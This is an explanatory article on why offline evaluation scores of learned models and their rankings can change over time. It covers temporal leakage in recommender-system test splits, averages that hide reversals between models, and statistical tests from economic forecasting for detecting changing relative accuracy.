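# Do offline evaluation scores of learned models stay stable over time?

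## What an offline score is and what can change over time

Offline evaluation means scoring a learned model on stored data, without showing its outputs to live users. A learned model, such as a film recommender or a spam filter, is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The evaluator keeps back some of the stored examples, runs the model on them and measures how close its outputs are to the recorded answers, usually as a single number. Other methods need more resources. Online evaluation compares how real customers respond to rival models, so it needs a running service with plenty of customers. A user study recruits people to try the system under controlled conditions. Offline evaluation is the most common method in recommender-system research. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites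 a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on it.

An offline score is based on data collected up to some date, but people use the model after that date, so a score that was accurate at first may not stay accurate. Both the level (how high a model scores) and the ranking (the order of several models by score) can change over time. A company needs an accurate level to estimate how many bad recommendations its customers will see, but an accurate ranking is enough to choose between two models.

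### A film recommender and its test set

Netflix released just over 100 million film ratings for a public competition that ran from 2006 to 2009. The ratings came from about 480,000 customers and covered 17,770 films. Each rating lists the customer, the film, the date and the number of stars. A recommender has to predict how many stars a customer would give a film she hasn't rated yet.

To test the model, the evaluator splits the recorded ratings into a training set and a test set. The model learns only from the training set. The score comes from comparing its predictions for the test set with the stars customers gave.

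Much depends on how the evaluator splits the data into training and test sets. In a random split, the evaluator ignores dates, shuffles all the ratings, and puts, for example, 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. In a chronological split, the evaluator picks a date, trains the model on ratings from before it, and tests on later ones. Mancino and colleagues reviewed 517 papers and recorded the split for each dataset that each paper used, 1,497 cases in all. Random splits like the 80/20 one made up 35.8% of the cases, and another 21.2% held back one randomly chosen rating per user. Only 12.3% held back the most recent share of the data, and some of those split each user's history separately, with no common date.

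A random split causes temporal leakage, which *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting such datasets, defines as training data containing information that would not be available at prediction time. For example, when a rating from March 2001 is in the test set, the training set also contains ratings from 2002 through 2005, perhaps including thousands for the same film.

Many researchers test on each user's last action and train on everything earlier in that user's history. This split is chronological for each user, but it can still put later data in the training set because users stop at different times. If one customer's last rating dates from 2001 and another's from 2005, the training set for the 2001 prediction includes most of what the second customer did in the following four years. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, gives the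 example of a recommender that suggests whatever is most popular. Under this split, it can suggest items that became popular only after the test. Sun checked 88 papers from the 2020 to 2022 editions of RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, and found that 59.1% used either a random split or this last-action split. The choice of split affects scores, and *Time to Split* (2025), a comparison of splitting methods, found that it can also change how models rank.

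With a long record, an evaluator can do more than cut it once. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, cut the timeline into periods, trained a model on everything up to the end of each period, and scored every one of those models on every period. The result is a square table with entries

M(i, j) = score on period j of the model trained on data up to the end of period i.

A frozen model learns once and stays unchanged as later data arrives. If it learns from data up to the end of 2000, its later scores are M(2000, 2001), M(2000, 2002) and M(2000, 2003), all from one row of the table. A retrained model learns again at each step from the data available by then, so its scores are M(2000, 2001), M(2001, 2002) and M(2002, 2003), each one row below the last. If the frozen model's score falls, either the newer data no longer matches what the model learned or the newer cases are harder.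 Retraining on fresh data may hide such a change in the data. Two studies of the same data can therefore report opposite trends and both be right, if one freezes its model and the other retrains.

### Three metrics

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. With 80 right out of 100, it is 80/100 = 0.80.

Root mean square error (RMSE) suits predictions of a quantity, such as a star rating. It is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. If a model predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the customers gave 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the RMSE is √((1 + 0 + 4)/3) = 1.29. Because the errors are squared, one miss by two stars counts as much as four misses by one star. In the Netflix competition, guessing each film's average rating scored 1.054, Netflix's own system scored about 0.95, and the team that won the million-dollar prize scored about 0.86.

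Often a service has no star ratings to predict and knows only what people clicked or watched. The task is then to order a list so that the films a viewer wants come near the top, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) sets out. The usual metric is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In the form that appears in *The Environmental Impact of Ensemble Techniques in Recommender Systems* (2025), the evaluator divides the relevance of the item at each position i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the best possible order. Higher scores are better, and a perfect order scores 1. For example, suppose a viewer wants two of the three films in a list, those in positions 1 and 3, and each of the two has relevance 1. The list's total is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1.5. The best order would put the two films in positions 1 and 2, for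 a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92.

### Level and ranking

Models' scores can change without affecting their ranking, as when ten models all lose ten points of accuracy between January and June. The ranking can also change when scores barely do, for example if two models at 0.801 and 0.800 trade places.

There is some reason to expect model rankings to be more stable than scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls model rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, which are public test sets on which many groups compare their models. The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely did better on the much bigger ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that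 is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets.

These comparisons are good evidence about moving from one dataset to another, but weaker evidence about moving from one year to the next, since none of them follows a set of models through time. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also makes an exception for benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, because adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

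To say how far two rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's tau. Go through every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 43 pairs and disagree on 2, tau is (43 − 2)/45, or about 0.91.

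A tau of 0.91 means near-perfect agreement across the table as a whole, but one of those two disagreeing pairs can be the top two models. Tau gives every pair the same weight, so a swap between first and second place lowers it only as much as a swap between ninth and tenth. It also ignores the gaps between scores, so two models with nearly equal scores count as much as two with very different scores. Someone who plans to use only the top model should check the top of the table as well as tau.

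### What can move a score

It helps to write down what a score estimates. Let x be an input (a customer and a film), y the right answer (the stars she gives), and f the model. Let s measure how well the model's answer f(x) matches y, and let P_t stand for the whole population of cases that turn up at time t, with their answers. Then

level of f at time t = average of s(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) from P_t.

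RMSE takes a square root at the end, which doesn't affect what follows. A change in the reported number must come from a change in P_t, a change in f, or chance differences in which cases the evaluator sampled.

The population of inputs can change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Holzinger and Colletti use a model to label the sitter's sex in 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The two sexes stay roughly balanced across the century, but hairstyles, clothes and accessories change a great deal, so a model trained on the early portraits has to classify later ones with styles that were absent from its training data.

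The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which is called concept drift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of audiences losing interest in Westerns. The correct prediction for a Western is then lower, even if the film and the viewer are the same, so a model that keeps giving its old answer becomes wrong.

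The mix of cases can also change over time. Holzinger and Colletti also have models sort scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025 into subject categories, and the share of each category shifts over those years. Such a shift can change a model's score even if the model is as good as before on each kind of case. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a model labels 90% of physics papers and 70% of computer science papers correctly. If the test set is 80% physics and 20% computer science, the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. If only 40% is physics, its accuracy is 0.78, and a second model that labels 80% of both kinds correctly now scores higher instead of lower.

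These causes can seldom be separated in real data. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the declining accuracy on the yearbook portraits to a change in both the inputs and their meaning. In the Netflix data, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004. Customers may have begun to rate the same films more generously, or to watch and rate films that suited them better. Either change would affect a recommender's overall score, and you couldn't tell from that score which one had occurred.

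The model can also change, because the same method usually produces better predictions when it has more training data. Beel (2017), in *It's Time to Consider 'Time' when Evaluating Recommender-System Algorithms*, describes Mendeley, a service for managing academic papers. The precision of its recommendations (the share of suggested items that were relevant) rose from 0.025 at launch to 0.4 after six months. Beel attributes this to growing numbers of users, items and ratings. That is plausible for a service that started with no data, but the two figures alone can't rule out that Mendeley's engineers also improved the system during those months.

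A model can also change while keeping the same name, even if its training set doesn't grow. According to Sun, the recommender behind the Google Play app store learns from data within a certain period and needs retraining whenever a new batch arrives. Two scores for "the Google Play recommender" taken a month apart are therefore scores of two different models. Monolith, a recommender from the company BytePlus, can update its parameters by the minute.

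Scores can also differ by chance. In the Netflix competition, the organisers kept two hidden sets of about 1.4 million ratings each, chosen to have similar statistical properties. Netflix's own system, trained only on the public ratings, had an RMSE of 0.9514 on one and 0.9525 on the other. This gap came only from which ratings each set contained. Differences this small also affected the order at the top. One team led the eventual winners by 0.0001 on the set whose scores contestants could see, tied with them on the set that decided the prize, and lost because it had submitted 20 minutes later.

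Most test sets are small enough that scores vary noticeably by chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.80 and a test set of 1,000 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 0.013. An unchanged model could easily score 0.81 one month and 0.79 the next on fresh test sets drawn from the same distribution. It's therefore worth checking whether a change is larger than sampling error would explain before looking for another cause.

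### How common single numbers are

A single-number score gives one metric value for a whole test set or period, so it shows none of these changes. Beel points out that an RMSE of 0.82 on a film dataset collected over ten years is an average over those ten years. With only that number, a reader's best guess is that the model did equally well throughout.

Yet researchers in this field mostly publish single numbers. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, looked at all 67 full and short papers from the 2020 RecSys conference. Of the 55 that evaluated algorithms, 89% gave only single-number metrics, and the other 11%, about six papers, showed any metric over time. This was a quick count of one conference in one year, by two researchers who were arguing for reporting metrics over time, but with a gap of 49 papers to six, a few borderline cases are unlikely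 to change the result.

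## How an average can hide a reversal

Two models can swap ranks during the months a test set covers without their averages over the whole period showing it. Beel's 2017 proposal illustrates this with an invented example. A researcher has twelve months of usage data from a recommender system that ran two algorithms, A and B, and computes one metric, such as precision, for each. A averages 0.48 and B averages 0.67, so the researcher recommends B. But over the year A climbs from 0.14 to 0.90 while B falls from 0.83 to 0.53, and A is ahead from month nine onwards. If those trends continue, anyone who installs B in month thirteen gets the worse algorithm.

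The averages are an equally poor guide to how high each model scores. By month twelve, A scores 0.42 above its average and B 0.14 below.

The example is hypothetical, and Beel acknowledged that there was little evidence of such reversals in practice. Little earlier work had plotted metrics over time, and the variations it found were seldom strong enough to change which algorithm looked best.

### Where two lines cross

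Straight lines between Beel's end points make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let t be the number of months after month one, so that month twelve is t = 11. Then

A(t) = 0.14 + 0.0691t

B(t) = 0.83 − 0.0273t.

The average of a straight line is halfway between its two ends, which gives 0.52 for A and 0.68 for B, close to Beel's own figures. B starts 0.69 ahead and loses 0.0964 of that lead every month, so the lines cross after 0.69/0.0964 = 7.2 months. That falls between month eight and month nine, and A first leads in month nine, as in Beel's version. In general,

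crossing time = initial gap / difference in slopes,

where the initial gap is the leader's score minus the other model's, and the difference in slopes is the other model's slope minus the leader's. With equal slopes the lines never cross. A negative answer means that they crossed before the record began.

Because the lines are straight, the gap between the two averages equals the gap at the midpoint of the record, here 5.5 months after month one, when B still led by 0.16. The model with the higher average is therefore the one that was ahead at the midpoint. That model also leads in the latest scores if the lines crossed in the first half of the record, but it has already fallen behind if they crossed in the second half, as they did here.

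More data corrects this only slowly. If both lines continue past month twelve, and A stays at 1 after reaching it, B keeps the higher average over all months so far until month sixteen, seven months after A took the lead. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, report that the all-time average failed on real data, with language models that sort scientific preprints into categories.

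The formula is less useful for predicting a crossing than for describing one. If a model leads by 0.02 and its rival closes the gap by 0.002 a month, their scores will cross in ten months. If the evaluator measures that gain as 0.001, the predicted crossing moves to twenty months. An error that small is easy to make when chance can shift each monthly score by 0.01.

### Four patterns with the same average

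Scheidt and Beel illustrated four ways two algorithms' scores might develop over time when each algorithm is reported with a single number. The gap between the scores may stay constant, or the scores may have crossed in the past, may cross in the future, or may cross repeatedly. The invented figures below give one example of each case. Every entry is model P's score minus model Q's in one period, and P leads by 0.05 on average in all four rows.

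| Pattern | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Crossed in the past | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Crossing in the future | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Repeated crossings | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

With a constant gap, the average gives the right winner and the right margin for every period, though not necessarily the right level.

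Where P overtook Q early on, P has the higher average score, but its average lead is only 0.05, compared with 0.13 in the latest period. The scores of Beel's algorithms also cross, but later, so the algorithm that is behind in the latest period still has the higher average.

A future reversal is harder to detect. P is ahead in every recorded period, so the average, the latest score and the number of periods won all favour P. Only the trend shows that Q may overtake P. P's lead shrinks by 0.02 each period, and if that continues, Q will be ahead in period six.

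When the scores cross repeatedly, the average correctly shows that P has done better overall, but it doesn't reliably show which model did better in any single period. Q did better in two of the five periods. An evaluator who tested only in period four would have chosen Q, which led by 0.06, and one who tested only in period five would have chosen P, which led by 0.10.

### The average as a weighted sum

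All of these cases fit one formula. For each period t, let the loss difference d_t be A's average error minus B's, so that a negative number means A did better. (For a metric like precision, where higher is better, the error can be 1 minus the score.) Then

overall loss difference = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_T d_T,

where T is the number of periods and the weight w_t is the share of all test cases that come from period t. For RMSE the errors are squared errors, since the model with the smaller mean squared error also has the smaller RMSE.

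Positive and negative terms cancel in this sum. In the straight-line version of Beel's example, the loss differences add up to 2.82 against A over months one to eight and 0.90 in A's favour over months nine to twelve. The net difference is 1.92 against A, or an average of 0.16 a month, which hides the fact that A did better in the last four months.

The sum also depends on the weights, just as which of two models scored higher depended on the mix of physics and computer science papers. Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately, and they just reflect how much data each period supplied. For example, A might get 60% of cases right in period one and 90% in period two, while B gets 80% and then 75%. A's loss minus B's is then +0.20 in period one and −0.15 in period two.

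| Test cases from periods 1 and 2 | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Overall loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.750 | 0.775 | +0.025 |
| 500 and 1,500 | 0.825 | 0.7625 | −0.0625 |

B beats A by 0.20 on the first test set and loses by 0.15 on the second. If w₁ is the share of test cases from period one, the two models' averages are equal when 0.20w₁ = 0.15(1 − w₁), or w₁ = 3/7, and B has the better average when w₁ is larger. A service whose traffic is growing supplies more cases in its later months, so an average over cases gives those months more weight, whereas an average of monthly scores weights every month equally. Two researchers could take the same predictions, average the scores in these two ways and recommend different models.

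Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, generalised this for economic forecasting. Model A ranks above model B if a weighted sum of expected loss differences across periods is zero or less, where the weights can be any non-negative numbers. Several standard tests correspond to particular choices of weights. The most common one weights every period equally from some start date onwards and ignores earlier periods, so the researcher's choice of start date can determine the result. Smetanina forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns with two versions of a standard model and varied the start of the evaluation period. One version was significantly better for some start dates and the other was for others, while for many the test found no significant difference.

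The weights in an average need not depend on the number of cases. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, weight each period by one over the standard deviation of its loss differences, so noisy periods count for less. This makes it easier to detect an overall difference between two models. It also changes what "better overall" means, since a model that does well mainly in noisy periods benefits less from those periods.

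If two models, A and B, face the same test cases and A scores higher in every period, A's weighted average is also higher, whatever the weights. This may not hold when the models handle different cases, as they may in the logs of a live system. Suppose A scores 0.50 to B's 0.45 in a hard month and 0.80 to B's 0.75 in an easy one. If A served 900 requests in the hard month and 100 in the easy month, and B the reverse, B's average is 0.72 and A's is 0.53, even though A scored higher in both months. Beel's imaginary researcher has data from a system that used both algorithms, so she would need to check for this kind of reversal before comparing even the averages.

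Keeping the whole running total of loss differences, instead of only its final value, is a simple way to stop the cancelling from hiding a reversal. Siliverstovs (2017) argues that averaging squared errors over a whole sample masks how relative performance develops, and tracks it with this running total, as Welch and Goyal had done for stock returns. The total rises while A is doing worse and falls while A is doing better. In the straight-line example, it climbs to 2.82 in month eight and then drops to 1.92 by month twelve. The peak marks the crossing, but the average uses only the final value. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, had already objected more generally that looking for the model that is best on average discards the information in this path.

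### Changing data and changing accuracy

An evaluator might hope to find reversals by looking for changes in the data instead of scoring the models again. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives four small mathematical examples of why this can fail. In each, an outcome y depends on an input x:

y = βx + noise.

A change in β is concept drift, while a change in the variance of x (how widely x is spread) is covariate shift. Rossi shows that a change in β is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in a model's accuracy, or in its accuracy relative to another model's. The formulas are Rossi's, but the numbers here are invented.

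Start with a forecaster who always predicts zero. The expected squared error is

variance of the noise + β² × variance of x.

Suppose the noise has variance 1. If β rises from 1 to 2 while the variance of x falls from 4 to 1, the expected error is 1 + 1 × 4 = 5 before the change and 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 after it. The forecaster's score stays the same even though the relation between x and y has doubled in strength. If instead β stays at 1 and the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the expected error rises from 2 to 5, even though the relation between x and y hasn't changed.

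The comparison of two models can also stay the same while β changes. Rossi sets the zero forecaster against one who estimates β from a fixed number of recent observations. In the simplest version x is always 1 and the estimate uses only the latest observation, so this forecaster predicts that y will repeat itself. With noise variance 1, the expected squared errors are

repeat forecaster: (new β − old β)² + 2

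zero forecaster: (new β)² + 1.

If β falls from 2 to 1.25 and then to 1.025, both forecasters have an expected error of 2.56 after the first change and 2.05 after the second. The errors are equal because using an outdated, noisy estimate adds as much expected error for the repeat forecaster as ignoring β adds for the zero forecaster.

In the remaining example β is constant and the comparison changes anyway. One forecaster knows β and uses x. The other predicts the average of the last R outcomes. The uninformed forecaster's expected squared error exceeds the informed one's by

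β² × (v + V/R²) + s/R,

where v is the variance of the input behind the next outcome, V is the sum of the variances of the inputs behind the R outcomes in the average, and s is the variance of the noise. Take β = 1, s = 1 and R = 4. In a calm spell every input has variance 1, and the gap is 1 + 4/16 + 1/4 = 1.5. Then the variance of x jumps to 4. In the first turbulent period the average still rests on four calm outcomes, and the gap is 4 + 4/16 + 1/4 = 4.5. Four periods later the average consists entirely of turbulent outcomes and the gap is 4 + 16/16 + 1/4 = 5.25. The informed forecaster's expected error is 1 throughout.

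So the gap more than triples with no change in β. But no term in the formula can be negative, and the informed forecaster forecasts better in every period. Rossi's use of "unstable relative performance" includes changes in the margin between two models, so a finding of instability doesn't by itself show that their ranking changed.

A small change to the example makes the ranking actually reverse. Suppose the forecaster who uses x reads it from a faulty instrument that adds an error of variance 2. That forecaster's expected squared error is now 1 + 2 = 3 at all times. The zero forecaster's is 2 in a calm spell and 5 in a turbulent one, so the zero forecaster does better only in calm spells, even though β stays fixed at 1. The process as a whole could still be stationary, with calm and turbulent spells alternating forever with fixed probabilities. Smetanina notes that relative performance can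 change over time even when the data-generating process is stationary.

Some of Rossi's examples are better guides to practice than others. The examples in which β changes while accuracy stays the same require an exact balance, and in the two-forecaster case β has to follow one particular path to keep it. They prove that such cases are possible without showing that they are common. For accuracy to change under a constant β, inputs need only be more spread out at some times than at others, which often happens. Rossi advises measuring forecasting accuracy directly, with a method that allows for instability, instead of testing for breaks in β. By the same reasoning, an alert that a model's inputs have shifted is a good reason to score the models again, though their ranking may not have changed.

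### When the average is the right guide

An average over the whole record correctly shows which model did better over that period. B did outperform A over Beel's twelve months. But that doesn't settle which model to use next. Richter and Smetanina point out that the past winner is also the right choice for the future when relative performance is constant. If relative performance changes, another model may do better.

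However, the average can be reliable without constant performance. The future loss difference can also be written as a weighted sum, where each weight is the share of future cases that will resemble period t. If these shares match the weights in the test set, the overall average correctly estimates the future difference, even if the models' ranking reversed many times during the test period. For example, a shop's recommender P might do better from January to October, and Q in the run-up to Christmas. Last year's average is a sound basis for choosing one of them for all of next year if next year has the same seasons in the same proportions, but a poor basis for choosing a model for December.

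Thomas and colleagues state the usual form of this condition: the score on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of later performance as long as the later cases come from the same distribution. If the mix of cases will change in a known way, the evaluator can reweight the test results to match. In the two-period example above, A does better when the share of cases resembling period one is below three-sevenths, so someone who expects a share of 30% should choose A, even if B won on an evenly split test set. A steady trend is harder to handle because future periods resemble none of the past ones, so no set of weights will reproduce them. In *Forecast selection in unstable environments*, Richter and Smetanina (2025) instead try to predict the future loss differences directly.

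When performance is stable, the average is much more reliable than the latest score because it uses more data. Suppose two models have steady accuracies of 0.80 and 0.79, make errors independently, and are tested on 1,000 cases a month. Comparing only the latest month's scores picks the worse model about 29% of the time. Pooling twelve months of results reduces that to about 3%.

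## Testing for changing accuracy in economic forecasting

Two models can swap ranks from month to month by chance, even when neither the models nor the data are changing, so anyone who plots scores over time to look for reversals will find some. Economists often have decades of competing forecasts for the same quantity, so they met this problem early and developed statistical tests to distinguish real changes in accuracy from chance.

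### How often chance swaps two models

Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 80% and another 78%, and each handles its own 500 cases a month, as when a live system splits its traffic between two algorithms. The variances of independent scores add up, so the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) = 0.0258.

The expected gap is 0.02, or 0.78 standard errors. A normal variable falls at least that far below its mean about 22% of the time, so the worse model scores higher in about that share of months. Over a year, there is about a 95% chance that it scores higher at least once, and the leading model changes about four times on average. A chart of the scores would look like repeated crossings. To bring the monthly rate down to 5%, each model would need about 2,250 cases a month.

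Scoring both models on the same cases is usually an easier way to reduce the effect. A case then affects the gap only if one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If that happens in 10% of cases, the better model must be the correct one in 6% and the worse model in 4%, and the standard error of the gap is √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²)/500) = 0.0141. The worse model then leads in only about 8% of months. An unusually hard batch of cases lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. The improvement depends on the models failing on many of the same cases. If they never failed on the same case, the worse model would lead in nearly 25% of months, slightly more often than with separate cases.

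Economists get this benefit automatically, because rival forecasts of inflation face the same inflation figures. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, give a formula for two forecasters whose errors are normally distributed with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. The variance of the difference between their squared errors is

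2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴) − 4ρ²σ₁²σ₂².

If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.9, this is 81% smaller than it would be with uncorrelated errors.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano published the usual test for comparing two forecasts in 1995, and *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, still describes it as the standard one. It starts from the loss differences d_t. If d̄ is their average over T periods, the test statistic is

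DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂ measures how noisy the loss differences are. If the models are equally accurate, DM lies outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a researcher who gets a value outside that range concludes that one model is better. With 100 months, an average difference of 0.3 and a σ̂ of 2, DM is 10 × 0.3/2 = 1.5, and the researcher can't rule out chance.

σ̂ is the difficult part because loss differences in neighbouring months tend to be similar, for example when one recession upsets several forecasts in a row. A record of 100 months therefore contains less information than 100 independent cases, so σ̂² has to estimate the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between each month and the months after it. If 75% of each month's deviation carries over to the next month, the long-run variance is seven times the ordinary one. Martins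 and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, simulated such data for equally accurate models. Tests that allowed for too little of the carry-over found a difference nearly 70% of the time instead of the intended 5%. σ̂ can be calculated in many ways, and the choice matters in short records, so *ForeComp* (2026), a software package for these comparisons, includes more than half a dozen versions of the test.

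All of this assumes that the loss differences are stationary, so that one model's expected lead over the other is constant. Harvey and colleagues found that when the differences aren't stationary, the Diebold-Mariano test almost never rejects the hypothesis that two models are equally accurate on average if that hypothesis is true. In a large sample, the rejection rate falls from the intended 5% to zero. The test also becomes worse at detecting a real difference in the averages.

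An invented example shows why. A's error is lower than B's by 0.7 for 50 months and then higher by 1.3 for 50 months, with independent noise of variance 1 added. The average difference is 0.3 in B's favour, and with the correct σ of 1 the statistic is 10 × 0.3/1 = 3, which clearly favours B. But the usual estimate of σ measures each month's deviation from the overall average of 0.3. The first 50 months are all about 1 below that average and the next 50 are all about 1 above it, which looks like very persistent noise. With an allowance for four months of carry-over, σ̂ is about 2.4 and the statistic drops to 1.2. Harvey and colleagues fix this by measuring deviations from a smoothed local average instead.

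Their version gives a valid answer about the average, though not about which model is ahead by the end.

### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2007) proposed a fluctuation test in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*. It tests the whole path of the loss difference.

1. Compute the loss difference for every period.
2. Choose a window of m periods, such as 36 months, and add up the loss differences inside it.
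3. Divide the sum by σ̂√m, where σ̂ comes from the whole record. This gives roughly a Diebold-Mariano statistic for that window alone.
4. Move the window forward one period at a time and plot the results as a line.
5. Draw a boundary at the same distance above and below zero. If the line crosses either boundary, reject the hypothesis that the models were equally accurate in every period.

The boundaries have to lie further out than ±1.96 because the line has many chances to cross them. A researcher who tested ten separate windows at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Giacomini and Rossi used simulations to find boundaries that the line has only a 5% chance of ever crossing if the models are equally accurate throughout. These boundaries lie further out when the window is a smaller share of the record, because more such windows fit in it.

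The choice of window can decide the result. Suppose A is better by 0.5 for 60 months, B is better by 0.5 for the next 60, and σ is 1. The line should peak at about 3.9 with a 60-month window, 3.0 with a 36-month window, and only 1.7 with a 12-month window, because a year of data is too noisy for a difference of 0.5 to stand out. With an 84-month window the peak is only about 2.0, because the window always includes months from both halves. The best window depends on how long each spell lasts, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) cites simulations in which windows covering a tenth of the record gave too many false alarms, while longer ones missed more real changes.

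Using a window also makes it harder to tell when accuracy changed. With 36 months in each window, the last point on the line describes the last three years as a whole, so the test provides little information about a reversal six months ago.

The clearest sign of a reversal is a line that crosses one boundary in one period and the opposite boundary in another. Crossing one boundary isn't in itself evidence of a reversal, because the line may lie beyond the upper boundary for the whole record if one model is always better by the same margin. The economic examples below mostly show something weaker than a reversal, a period in which one model is better followed by a period in which neither is.

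### The one-time reversal test

Giacomini and Rossi designed a second test for a single abrupt switch. If S_t is the running total of loss differences up to period t, and S_T the final total, the test computes

S_T² / (σ̂²T) + (S_t − (t/T)S_T)² / (σ̂²T × (t/T) × (1 − t/T))

for every possible switching date t in the middle 70% of the record, and takes the largest value. A result above 9.83 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

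The first term is the Diebold-Mariano statistic squared. The second measures how far the running total is from a straight line between its start and its end. When one model has a constant advantage, the total follows a straight line and the second term stays small. In the 120-month example, the total reaches −30 in month 60 and returns to zero by month 120. The first term is therefore 0, while the second is 30²/(120 × 0.25) = 30 in month 60, far above the threshold.

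Giacomini and Rossi also give separate 5% thresholds for the two terms, 3.84 for the first and 8.85 for the largest value of the second. If only the first term exceeds its threshold, one model was steadily better. If only the second does, relative accuracy changed and neither model was better overall. If both do, the result can't be attributed to one cause. The estimated time of the switch is the date with the largest second term. That date can't fall in the last 15% of the record, so in the example the estimate would be wrong for a switch in the last 18 months.

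Rossi recommends the fluctuation test for small, continuous changes and the one-time reversal test for large, sudden ones. The reversal test needs no window, but the researcher has to assume that there was only one switch. It's best to choose between the tests before looking at the plot, since running both and reporting only the one with a significant result raises the false-alarm rate again.

Both tests apply to a finished record. Giacomini and Rossi proposed a sequential test for someone who compares two models again every month. It recomputes the statistic on all the data so far and compares it with a slowly rising threshold. At the 5% level, the threshold is 2.80 at the end of the original record and 2.92 once the record has doubled in length. Like an all-time average, this test reacts slowly to a recent reversal.

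### How the tests can go wrong

A large reversal can itself make both of the main tests less likely to detect it. Giacomini and Rossi reported good detection rates in simulations, but Martins and Perron point out that those simulations used the ordinary variance, which makes no allowance for carry-over between periods. With that allowance, the reversal inflates σ̂, as it does in the Diebold-Mariano test. In one of Martins and Perron's simulations, the less accurate model became the more accurate one a third of the way through the record. With a window covering 70% of the record, the fluctuation test never detected more than about 37% of reversals, however large they were. With a 30% window, it detected up to about 90%. The one-time reversal test detected at most 55% to 60%.

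Martins and Perron recommend a test that searches for up to five shifts in the average loss difference. It measures noise around the shifted averages, so the shifts themselves don't count as noise. The test detected nearly all large reversals. It also tests a different hypothesis, that the margin between the models is constant, whatever its size. This makes it better for finding change, because a steady lead doesn't trigger it, but both a growing lead and a reversal will.

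A very short, very large shock causes a different failure. Suppose one quarter out of 80 has an enormous loss difference D and the rest are negligible. Then d̄ is D/80, σ̂ is about D/√80, and

DM = √80 × (D/80) / (D/√80) = 1.

The statistic is close to 1 however large D is, so it never reaches 1.96. Iacone and colleagues proved a general version of this result and found the effect in forecasts of American GDP. Both the Diebold-Mariano and fluctuation tests found the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, more accurate than a naive benchmark when the quarters around the COVID-19 recession were left out, but not when they were included. They recommend leaving such quarters out and testing them separately, by comparing the loss difference during the crisis with its usual spread. Dropping them altogether would hide how the forecasts did when errors did the most harm.

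Data preparation can also create a reversal. Giacomini and Rossi compared how well a model of the European economy built from economic theory and purely statistical models fitted the data in windows of 70 quarters. When they removed the long-run trend by fitting it to the whole record, the theoretical model fitted better from the early 1990s. When they fitted the trend within each window, that lead disappeared, and one of the statistical models did better for nearly the whole record. They didn't measure forecast accuracy, but the problem is close to temporal leakage, since the trend in an early window depended on data from later years.

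### Exchange rates

In currency forecasting, the benchmark is the random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay the same. Another model, uncovered interest-rate parity, predicts that if British interest rates are higher than American ones, the pound will fall against the dollar just enough that investors gain nothing by moving their money to London.

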